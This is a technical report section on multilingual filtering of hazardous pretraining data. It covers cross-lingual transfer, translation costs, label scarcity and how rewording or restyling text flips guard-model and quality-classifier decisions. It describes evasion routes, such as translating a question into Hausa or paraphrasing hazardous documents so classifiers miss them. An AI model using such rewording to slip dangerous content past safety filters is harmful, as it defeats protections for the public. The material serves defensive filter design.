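A language model can learn something from text in one language and repeat it in another, so low recall in Hausa can matter even if few users speak it. Lu and Koehn (2024) tested this kind of transfer with false news in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*. They took summaries of 100 real news stories and made a false version of each by adding a false claim. GPT-4o then expanded each real summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20. The real articles were in English, and the false ones were in one of nine languages. Lu and Koehn fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each language and asked each copy 100 questions about the false claims in all nine languages.

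When the question was in the same language as the false articles, at least 60 of the 100 answers repeated the false claim. When the question was in English, at least 20 did, whatever the language of the articles. When the articles were in one widely used language and the question was in another, such as German and French, the number of false answers often exceeded 40. A copy trained only on the real news produced almost no false claims. The results for Hausa are unclear, because the paper reports 82 false answers to questions in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, which conflicts with the minimum of 20 it reports for questions in English.

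The experiment probably overstates how far missed hazards would spread. Each copy had also learned from 100 English articles about the same event, which gave the false claim an English context. A filter that worked well in English would have removed most of that context. Lu and Koehn also used fine-tuning, which can teach a model a claim more strongly than a few pages in a huge pretraining corpus would.

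Further training on English text, meant to make the models forget the claims, removed about 90% of the false answers to English questions, but many remained when the question was in the language of the false articles. Someone who tested only in English would have thought the problem nearly solved. A developer who filters mainly English text and then tests the model with English questions could make the same mistake.

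In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They continued pretraining a small English model (572 million parameters) on Persian web text from which they had removed particular facts. They then tested it on 500 facts, each with five possible answers. The table covers only facts the model got right in English.

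| Persian training text | Also correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Without any sentence that names the fact's subject | 39.9% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 48.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference. With every mention of the subject gone from the Persian text, the model still kept about two-fifths of the advantage that Persian training had given it:

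(39.9 − 27.5) / (59.7 − 27.5) ≈ 0.39.

Knowledge therefore transfers between languages, but far from completely. In the third row, filtering out only the sentences that connected a subject with its answer left much of the knowledge in place, probably because the model could still connect the two across sentences.

Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while the model got roughly half the facts right in Persian when the subject had 100,000 to 10 million mentions. A dangerous method that appears on only a few pages the classifier missed may therefore transfer little. The test used one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts, so transfer between related languages could be greater.

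Larger models seem to carry more knowledge across languages, though the comparison is loose. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tested models on facts from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia. When Gemini 2.0 Pro could recall a fact in the original language, it could also give it in other languages 65% of the time. That figure may understate what such models know, because *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) raised scores on the same test by up to 21% by having models work through the question in another language before answering.

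Even if knowledge doesn't transfer between languages, a determined English speaker can translate a question into Hausa, ask the model in Hausa and translate the answer back. Low recall in one language can therefore weaken the filter for everyone, provided the model can answer in that language.

### What the labelled data leaves out

Labelled examples for training or testing filters in languages other than English are scarce. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that cover French, Swahili or Hausa to see which of six kinds of harm had native examples, meaning text originally written in the language. In the table, "translated" includes translations adapted by native speakers.

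| Harm | French | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | Native | Translated only | None |
| Extremism | Translated only | Native, in part | None |
| Sexual content | Native | Translated only | Translated only |
| Misinformation | Translated only | Native | Translated or synthetic only |

French and Swahili each have native examples for four of the six hazards, and Hausa has them for two. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain this pattern. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has none.

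Counting the datasets also overstates the coverage. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, and one Hausa dataset has 300 published examples, although its paper describes 986. None of the Hausa data uses Ajami, the Arabic-based script some people use to write the language, so a builder can't use it to check for the script problem that caused the Hindi lexicon to fail. One person rated each dataset, and the audit may have missed some resources because its search was not exhaustive.

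Translated examples leave out the ways people talk about a harm in their own language. Onuoha and colleagues point to idioms and euphemisms, which matter most for self-harm and sexual content, the categories where Swahili and Hausa have no native data. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings that a safety judgment depends on. Nicholas and Bhatia add that machine translation can produce words that native speakers don't use.

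The audit covers general harms, not weapons knowledge, and translation may lose less when the subject is weapons. Scientific papers use fairly standard terms, so a translated paper probably resembles a native one. Forum posts are harder because people refer to materials by local nicknames that no translation of an English post will contain. A builder can translate English hazard examples into dozens of languages, as *HaloGuard 1.0* did for chat safety in 46 languages, but a test set made that way would not show whether the filter recognises those nicknames.

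## Labelling and training in many languages

A builder whose labelled hazards are mostly in English has four main ways to cover other languages. They differ in what, if anything, the builder translates, and therefore in where errors enter.

### Four ways to cover a language

The simplest approach is to translate every document into English and run the existing English classifier on the translation. This needs no new training, and experts who read only English can check the results. But the filter can be no better than the translator, and language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for chat prompts in 46 languages, reports that a model once answered a translation request with a refusal in Swahili, and a keyword check let the refusal through as a harmless example. If that happened during a corpus scan, the classifier would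 score the refusal as harmless and the dangerous document would stay in the corpus.

A builder can instead translate the labelled set and train a multilingual student on it. This takes far less translation, and the translations keep the original labels. However, the student trains only on translated text in the new languages, so it may miss nicknames and phrases that native speakers use.

Having the teacher label documents originally written in each language avoids translation. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPERON* for the related task of judging text quality. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 250,000 French and 250,000 English documents as low, medium or high quality, and the team trained a student on the labels. Of 1,462 documents that the teacher had labelled low, the student rated 922 (63%) low and only 77 high. These figures combine the two languages, so they don't show whether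 French was harder. This method typically fails when the teacher doesn't recognise a hazard in a particular language, because the student learns to miss it too.

The last option is to run one multilingual encoder over the whole corpus and train a small classifier network for each language on its output. The encoder turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier turns the embedding into a score. The labels still have to come from translation, a teacher or experts, and the usual weakness is that some languages have too few.

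### A worked cost comparison

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a 20-terabyte web corpus in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Its French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian parts hold 2.37 billion documents, according to *DAiSy* (2026). Suppose a builder wants to filter those six languages and has 200,000 labelled English documents, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

Two published rates give the rest. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about 5 million documents into English with a 32-billion-parameter model in roughly 750 hours on H100 GPUs, or 150 hours per million documents. Godey and colleagues scored 6.5 billion documents with a small encoder in about 2,800 GPU-hours, or 0.43 hours per million. The costs are then

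translating the corpus: 2,370 × 150 ≈ 355,500 GPU-hours

translating the labelled set into six languages: 6 × 0.2 × 150 = 180 GPU-hours

scoring the corpus with a small encoder: 2,370 × 0.43 ≈ 1,000 GPU-hours.

The table's figures for native labels are based on the teacher labelling 200,000 documents in each language, with each label costing no more than a translation. That limit is probably too high for a teacher of the same size, since a label is much shorter than a translation.

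| Method | Translation or labelling | Scoring or embedding | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the corpus | 355,500 | 1,000 | 356,500 |
| Translate the labelled set | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Teacher labels native documents | Up to 180 | 1,000 | Up to 1,180 |
| Small classifiers on shared embeddings | Up to 180 | 1,000 | Up to 1,180 |

Translating the corpus takes about 300 times as much compute as any of the alternatives. This ratio is rough because the two teams used different GPUs and the table leaves out the compute used to train the student, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference. Translation is still practical for a small part of the corpus. A million Hausa pages would take about 150 hours.

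The scoring rate covers only the first 512 tokens of each document. Documents in these six languages average about 960 tokens, so scoring them in full would roughly double the cost.

Native labels also take more compute when hazards are rare. If one document in 10,000 contains a hazard, finding 1,000 hazards in each language would mean labelling 60 million documents in total, which takes 9,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. A builder can reduce this by searching first with keywords or an early version of the student, but will then find mostly the hazards that those tools already detect.

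Reusing stored embeddings saves compute when the definition of a hazard changes. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used about 4,000 H100 hours to compute embeddings for 20 languages. With those stored, training a new classifier takes minutes on a CPU, and filtering five of the languages took about 60 CPU-hours.

### Evidence from quality filters

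Nobody has published a comparison of these methods on hazardous text. The best evidence comes from a related task, choosing good-quality documents for pretraining. Researchers usually judge these quality classifiers by training a language model on the text they select and averaging the model's benchmark scores.

Messmer and colleagues built FineWeb2-HQ by filtering FineWeb2 with a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. They trained each classifier on XLM-R embeddings to tell exam questions, instructions and similar material from random web pages. They tested the method in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, ranking the resulting language models on each benchmark. Models trained on text selected by the embedding classifiers had an average rank of 4.35 (lower is better), compared with 7.17 for fastText and 8.72 for unfiltered text.

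In their results, text selected using positive examples from only one collection, which supplied fewer than 2,000 per language, produced a worse language model than unfiltered text. So did text selected using a small collection whose German part was mostly driving-test questions. Someone building a hazard classifier could easily have even fewer examples in most languages, and examples just as narrow.

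Separate classifiers for each language may not be necessary. Sabolčec and colleagues compared FineWeb2-HQ with text chosen by a single classifier that was built on the same approach and covers more than 100 languages. Models with a billion parameters averaged 0.409 when trained on FineWeb2-HQ and 0.412 when trained on the single classifier's selection. The difference could be chance, but the result gives no reason to split scarce hazardous examples by language.

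In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing the methods directly. They trained quality classifiers for 17 languages besides English and used each to select pretraining text for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the classifier's labels | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| English documents labelled, then translated | 50.96 |
| Native documents translated into English for labelling | 50.02 |
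| Native documents labelled by GPT-4o | 49.19 |
| No classifier, 50% more text | 48.66 |

Translating labelled English documents performed best, and also beat FineWeb2-HQ by 51.81 to 48.97 on the 13 languages both cover. But the comparison with GPT-4o's labels doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because GPT-4o judged educational value alone, while the two better classifiers learned from the combined judgments of four English raters. Their advantage may come mostly from better labels.

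Sabolčec and colleagues translated in the opposite direction, into English. They took a random 0.1% of the documents in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, translated them and scored the translations with two existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original text. This keeps the topics and style of web pages written in each language in the training set, and limits the compute-heavy translation to a small sample. They had also found that their translation models worked better into English than out of it.

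The resulting classifiers did about as well as the best earlier one, which relied on examples in each language. Language models with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.532 and 0.534 with the two new classifiers, 0.534 with the earlier one and 0.529 without a quality classifier. A version trained on English alone was competitive at one billion parameters, but at 8 billion it scored 0.593 on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 0.616 for the version trained on all the languages.

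### What carries over to hazards

These studies make it likely that a student model with a multilingual encoder can learn a judgment from English labels and apply it in other languages. They are much weaker evidence about recall. A hazard filter may have failed if it misses a third of the dangerous pages, but a quality filter can miss a third of the good pages and still fill a training set with good ones, with barely any change in benchmark scores.

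Using one score threshold for every language is a bigger problem. Sabolčec and colleagues found that their classifier gave lower scores in languages missing from its training data, though it still ranked encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages. The lower scores didn't hurt their results because they kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language. A hazard filter with a single threshold would miss more hazardous documents in those languages.

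Quality also tends to show throughout a page, while a hazard may occupy only one paragraph. Messmer and colleagues averaged the encoder's output over the first 512 tokens, which would dilute a short dangerous passage within those tokens and miss any that came after them. Anyone building a hazard classifier on stored embeddings should therefore compute one per chunk rather than one per document.

One technique from *MuRating* does look useful for hazards. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained their classifier partly on pairs made of the same text in two languages, with a penalty whenever the two scores differed. If d is the difference between the scores, the penalty is

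ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ln(1 + eᵈ).

The penalty is lowest, about 1.39, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. On 10,000 documents in several languages, classifiers trained with these pairs, and with pairs of different texts in different languages, scored translations of the same document more consistently. Someone building a hazard classifier could apply the same penalty to English papers and their Polish translations. This would make the two scores similar but wouldn't ensure that either is correct.

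The same team found that GPT-4o's ratings of the same text on a ten-point scale varied between languages, mostly in the middle of the scale, while its choices between two texts were more stable. A teacher's labels probably also vary most on borderline hazards. Asking the teacher which of two documents is more dangerous could give more consistent training labels, but the builder would still need experts to set the cutoff for removal on the resulting scale.

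### Translating both hazardous and harmless examples

Translating only the hazardous examples saves money but causes a serious error. An early version of HaloGuard did this, so every training example in Chinese characters was harmful, and the classifier could lower its training error by treating the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

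To address this, the HaloGuard team included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language. For each harmful English prompt, it had already written a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, and it now translated both. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no error rates for the early version, so it is unclear how much the change helped. In a separate adjustment, the team cut the share of translated harmless prompts in the training pool from 65.6% to 44.7%, because the higher share had reduced recall on harmful English prompts.

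The paper does report error rates for the finished classifiers. These are for the smaller one, with 0.8 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

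The paper calls the fix only partial, and compares these false alarm rates with 4.3%, the rate on a separate set of English benchmarks. The English row of the table is probably a fairer comparison. The published average for all languages is 23.9%, which matches an average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test of chat prompts. That test has ten European languages, three East Asian ones, and English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai:

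(10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.1 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) / 17 ≈ 23.9.

So all the rows very likely come from the same test, with Hindi as the only Indic language and Thai as the only Southeast Asian one. If so, the classifier flags harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about as often as in English, and script alone no longer seems to raise their scores. It still flags harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai about three times as often.

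The paper's own figures don't support its explanation for this, a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic training examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 27.7% for Arabic script, where the classifier does much better. Whatever the cause, balancing the classes wasn't enough, and the 4-billion-parameter version still flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts.

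Someone building a hazard classifier could recreate the problem in a less obvious form. If the Polish training set pairs translated hazardous papers with harmless web pages originally written in Polish, it contains both classes, but the student can learn to detect translated text instead of hazardous content. The builder therefore needs to add translated harmless papers to the training set, along with any hazardous examples they can find that were originally written in Polish.

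Refusals can also change the planned balance. The HaloGuard team typically lost 5% to 20% of harmful examples per language because models refused to translate them, and lost more in languages with little digital text. The team detected refusals by comparing each output with a bank of standard refusal phrases, using embeddings so that the check worked across languages. Another filter removed repetitive nonsense, which was common in one model's Yoruba translations.

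A language model also checked whether harmful translations had kept their meaning, but this check failed in Amharic. It rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the team switched it off for the African languages where it was unreliable. Leaving it on would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples and kept the harmless ones.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

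In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) checked translated examples without a model that could judge the target language. They translated English chat-safety examples into eight languages with Google Translate, which they chose partly because it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text. They then translated each example back into English, ran an English safety classifier on both the original and the back-translation, and discarded the example if the two labels differed.

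Back-translation catches translations that turn a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse, but it misses errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English. Suppose an English text says that a plant, meaning a factory, releases a toxic gas, and the translator chooses the Polish word for vegetation. That word becomes "plant" again when translated back, so the two English versions match even though the Polish one is wrong.

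The check also can't detect a mistake that the English classifier makes both before and after translation. If the classifier labels a dangerous protocol as safe both times, the labels agree and the example stays. The check also misses lost detail that doesn't change the label. A protocol could lose its temperatures and quantities and still be labelled hazardous because of its subject, and a student trained on enough such examples would learn to flag the subject instead of the instructions. Comparing scores would be more sensitive than comparing labels, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 shows that something has changed even though both scores are above a threshold of 0.5.

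A matching label also can't show that a native speaker would write the sentence that way. Joshi and colleagues had a language model rate the translations for accuracy, fluency, idiom and terminology, but set a low passing score to avoid discarding many examples.

Errors in the return translation have the opposite effect because they cause the check to discard good examples, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Borderline examples are probably the most likely to be discarded, since a small change in wording can move them across the threshold. A builder should review what the check removes before accepting the result, or the training set may lose the examples most useful for training the student.

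Training on translated data clearly helped on chat safety. Averaged over eight tests in nine languages, F1 was 64.2 for a guard model trained on English data and 81.7 for one trained on plain translations. Adapting names, customs and other cultural references before translation raised F1 to 82.8, and adding translated attempts to trick chatbots raised it to 83.1. Quality filtering, which includes the back-translation check, raised it to 84.2, but the results don't show how much of that last gain came from the check. Two of the eight tests came from the same translation pipeline as the training data.

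Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each model on prompts in 17 languages. Average F1 was 79.1 after training on English and Hindi, 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese, and 85.3 with twelve languages. Part of that gain comes from training directly on some of the tested languages. Even so, a builder with a limited budget would do well to start with a few languages that differ in script and family. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) translated safety data into ten Indic languages. They report that their model outperformed CultureGuard's on the languages tested and transferred usefully to six related languages left out of training.

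### Removing a fixed share in each language

*Apertus* describes the use of separate classifiers on a real multilingual corpus, though for toxicity and not for hazardous knowledge. The classifiers covered nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each language, the team trained a two-layer network on XLM-R embeddings of labelled documents. The team counted a document as toxic if annotators had found any degree of bias, violence or abuse in it, and dropped enough harmless documents to make the two classes equal in size. Because each network is trained on a single language, it can't learn to treat one language or script as more toxic than another.

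Equal classes help a network learn a rare category, but they inflate its scores. If a score s is accurate on the balanced set and the true share of toxic documents in the corpus is h, the real probability that a document is toxic is

h × s / [h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − s)].

When h is 1%, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8%, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove a lot of harmless text.

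The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, instead of using one threshold for all languages. This avoids the problem that Sabadin and colleagues found in another toxicity classifier, which scored harmless sentences far higher in some languages than in others. If all the scores in a language are too high, the ranking within that language stays the same, so the same documents are removed.

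But using a fixed share assumes that unwanted text is equally common in every language. Suppose two languages have a million documents each, and the classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

| Toxic share | Removed | Toxic documents removed | Toxic documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

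If a filter removes a share q of documents and the true toxic share is h, recall can't exceed q / h and precision can't exceed h / q. Even with a perfect ranking, the filter misses 30,000 toxic documents in one language and deletes 40,000 harmless ones in the other.

Hazardous knowledge is much rarer than toxicity, so a developer would remove a smaller share of documents, but the same limits apply. Removing 0.1% of the documents in each language would catch at most a third of the hazardous ones in a language where they make up 0.3%. In a language where they make up 0.01%, at least nine in ten removed documents would be harmless.

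The alternative is to use the same score threshold in every language, as *DAiSy* did when it selected good-quality text in six languages by keeping every document that scored at least 3 out of 5. The share selected can then reflect real differences between languages, but only if a given score means the same thing in each of them. The drop in scores that Sabolčec and colleagues found in unfamiliar languages suggests that it often won't. Developers of a hazard classifier can avoid both assumptions by labelling a sample from several score bands in each important language and using the estimated number of hazards to decide how much to remove from that language.

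## Reworded documents

Rewriting a document can change most of its words but keep its meaning, as when someone turns a research paper into a blog post. If the paper was hazardous, the post usually is too, so a classifier that judged only the content would give both nearly the same score. Classifiers for educational quality and chat safety often fail to score reworded text consistently, and hazard filters may have the same weakness.

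### How a classifier comes to rely on style

Training rewards a student model for using any feature that predicts the label. If most of the hazardous examples share a register (a level of formality and a set of stock phrasings), that register predicts the label and is easier to learn than the scientific content.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 hazardous documents, 950 of them in academic prose, and 1,000 harmless ones, 100 of them in academic prose. Academic prose is then 9.5 times as common among the hazardous documents (0.95 / 0.10), and informal prose is 18 times as common among the harmless ones (0.90 / 0.05). Take a document whose content alone makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is hazardous, which is a score of 0.90. If the student treats register as separate evidence, the score becomes

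in academic prose: 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 to 1, or 0.99

in informal prose: 9 / 18 = 0.5 to 1, or 0.33.

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes the paper and wrongly keeps the blog post. It would also delete a harmless paper whose content gives odds of 1 to 5, because that paper would score about 0.66. Testing on held-out documents from the same sources won't reveal either mistake, because register predicts the label there too.

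Quality filtering has a similar problem. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary web pages. In effect, the classifier gives the highest scores to the good documents that differ most from the ordinary pages, whatever the difference is. A hazard filter trained on expert-selected papers and random web pages has the same design. The lecture, exam and article rewrites in *Deep Ignorance* were an attempt to avoid this problem.

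### Measuring the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of documents whose keep-or-remove decision changes after a rewrite that preserves the meaning. To measure it, a builder pairs each document in a labelled set with a rewrite, then checks that the rewrite preserves both the meaning and the correct label. The label needs its own check because a rewritten protocol may keep its general sense but lose the quantities that made it dangerous, in which case a lower score is correct. The student then scores both versions, and the builder counts the decisions that change in each direction.

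Here are invented results for 200 hazardous documents.

| | Rewrite flagged | Rewrite missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Original missed | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The flip rate is (30 + 6) / 200, or 18%, and recall falls from 0.85 to 0.73. If 18 documents had flipped each way, the flip rate would have been the same but recall would not have changed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests how adding retrieved documents to a chatbot's prompt affects guard models. It makes a similar distinction, calling a change from a wrong answer to a right one a positive flip and the reverse a negative flip.

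Because each document is compared with its own rewrite, a fairly small set can give a useful estimate. If b documents flip one way and c the other, out of n, the standard error of the change in recall is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here that is about 0.029, so the 95% interval for the fall in recall runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.18.

The builder should count flips separately for hazardous and harmless documents. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, an 18% flip rate among hazards adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the flip rate for the whole corpus. Some researchers count a document as flipped if any of its rewrites changes the decision, so their flip rates rise with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of changing the decision, ten rewrites produce a flip rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

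### Web pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a large web corpus, and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length.

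Three distilled classifiers then scored both versions for educational value on a scale of about 0 to 5. Each has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens. The last column gives the share of pages that scored 2 or lower before rewriting and at least 3 after it. A score of 3 is a common threshold for keeping a page.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly reached 3 |
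|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the body gives 6%. Either figure is large compared with the share of pages that normally pass. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of filtering removes 90% of the data. If that rate applied here, about 10,000 of the 100,000 original pages passed, and rewriting added roughly 6,000 more.

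The average rise in score is a poor guide to the number of flips, because a page flips only if its score crosses the threshold. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest rise but let through more new pages than NemoCurator Nemotron. At a stricter threshold of 4, it still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. Even a large change in score may not cause a flip. One chatty review of a cup of tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 when Qwen rewrote it in the third person under a heading, but a threshold of 3 would have excluded both versions.

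Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested FineWeb-Edu on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area. They don't report how many pages fell below the threshold after rewriting, so their percentages count only the pages that rose above it. They acknowledge that some rewrites are inaccurate.

Not all of these flips are mistakes. The FineWeb-Edu teacher was prompted to grade pages by adding up points, some of which depend on the writing. A disorganised, incoherent page can still get two points, but the third requires coherence and the fourth a clear, consistent style. A tidier version of a messy page can therefore deserve a higher score. A definition of hazardous knowledge should give no credit for tidiness, so a similar change in a hazard filter would more clearly be an error.

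Some of the error comes from the teacher's labels. Three students on a natural language processing course graded each of 100 pages using the teacher's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B. This gap probably overstates how much the teacher overrates a typical page. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then picked equal numbers at each teacher score. High teacher scores are rare in the corpus, so this sample includes unusually many pages that the teacher may have overrated. The gap also doesn't show that style raised the teacher's scores. Testing that would require human and teacher scores for the original and rewritten versions of each page.

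The experiment tested classification of educational quality, so we can only infer that hazard filters have the same weakness. The inference is reasonable because developers build both kinds of classifier in much the same way. But hazard filters may track content more closely because they can rely on technical terms, which a Wikipedia-style rewrite usually keeps. The flip rate would probably be higher for rewrites in everyday language, which replace those terms.

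### Paraphrase tests on guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied a task closer to hazard filtering. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech detection, and then paraphrase its responses. They ran six guard models on the original responses and the paraphrases, grouped the responses by each guard model's score for the original, and counted a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed its label.

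When a guard model had confidently rated the original text unsafe, 36% to 75% of the reworded versions flipped to safe. Fewer than 1% flipped to unsafe when the model had confidently rated the original safe. A hazard filter that behaved this way would miss many reworded hazardous documents but raise few false alarms. The rates for unsafe texts are uncertain, because values like 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that there were few such texts.

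Some flips were also correct, because the paraphrase had changed the meaning. The small model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning, and it did this poorly. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, and it accepted only 57% of all the pairs that were. Counting only its most confident judgments raised the first figure to 92% but cut the second to under 7%. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with a sentence about preventing unauthorised access, which sounds like a security policy and which a guard model could reasonably rate safer. Anyone testing a hazard filter should therefore have experts read at least the pairs that flipped.

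The six models also did badly on texts reworded in styles such as legal prose and pirate talk. These rewrites flipped 6% to 49% of the models' confident "safe" ratings, while ordinary paraphrases flipped under 1%. A low flip rate on ordinary paraphrases therefore doesn't mean that a classifier will stay accurate when the style changes.

### Training on rewrites

The simplest remedy is to augment the training set with rewritten copies of labelled documents, each keeping its original label. The copies need to cover hazardous and harmless documents equally, because a rewriting model's habits can be easy to spot and the classifier could otherwise learn to associate them with one label. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had two small models turn web pages into maths problems and examined 1,000 outputs from each. Of the Qwen 3 outputs,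 115 began with identical text, while the most common opening from SmolLM2 appeared three times. Using several models and prompts should make the rewrites harder to recognise.

Another remedy is to penalise the classifier for scoring versions of the same text differently, as *MuRating* did with translations. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned their guard models this way without using any labels. For n versions of a text with scores p₁ to pₙ, the penalty is

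(1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − t|,

where t is a common target calculated from the scores themselves.

The average flip rate across the six models, with each confidence group weighted equally, fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled chatbot answers rose from 66.3% to 67.9%. The same model wrote the training and test paraphrases, so flips may have fallen partly because the six models had learned that model's style.

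Results on the unseen styles were more mixed. The table gives the share of texts that flipped, grouped by the guard model's score for the original.

| Guard model | Unsafe, before training | Unsafe, after | Safe, before training | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 85% | 27% | 13% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 20% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
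| Granite Guardian, 2B | 27% | 17% | 49% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% | 25% | 12% | 10% |

After training, flips from unsafe to safe became rarer in all six models, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common in three. In a corpus that is almost entirely harmless, that could mean many more false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because training changed the scores, and so changed which texts belonged to each group.

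The choice of target matters a great deal. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, flips became rare, largely because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell by about 1%. The results above come from a different target that depends on how the scores are spread. If one version looks much safer or much less safe than the rest, this target moves towards the majority.

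Even this target could harm a hazard filter. Suppose a dangerous paper scores 0.90 for hazard and three informal rewrites score 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The mean is 0.375, so training towards it would teach the student to miss all four versions. The spread-based rule would treat the one correct score as an outlier and set an even worse target of about 0.19. Without labels, neither method can identify the minority score as the correct one.

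A builder who has an expert label for the paper should therefore train the classifier on every checked rewrite with that label. The builder can then add a penalty to bring the scores closer together, since the labels will keep them on the right side of the threshold. The benefit for hazard filters is unproven because *Deep Ignorance* didn't test its rewrites separately.

Pinneri and Louizos also report fewer flips among texts with middling scores after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its confidence more accurate. For ShieldGemma, the rate in that group fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change any decision at that threshold or the total number of flips. It only moves texts from one confidence group to another.

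### Averaging over rewrites

A builder who can't retrain the student can rewrite each incoming document several times and average the scores. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested this on short texts in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*. In one test that isolates the effect of style, they restyled news articles as social media posts. BERT, trained on the original articles, classified the articles into four topics with 94.4% accuracy and the posts with 88.6%.

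They then had a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrite each post four times to resemble the training articles, and averaged BERT's predictions over the post and its rewrites. Accuracy rose to 89.7%, which recovers about a fifth of the loss:

(89.72 − 88.57) / (94.43 − 88.57) ≈ 0.20.

The gains were larger for toxicity, another related task. On datasets unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 61.1% with rewrites modelled on training examples and to 64.7% with plain paraphrases. With the former, averaging corrected false alarms but did not help BERT catch more toxic texts, so a similar result in a hazard filter would not improve recall. The language model was more useful as a classifier than as a source of rewrites, reaching 71.8% when it classified the texts itself.

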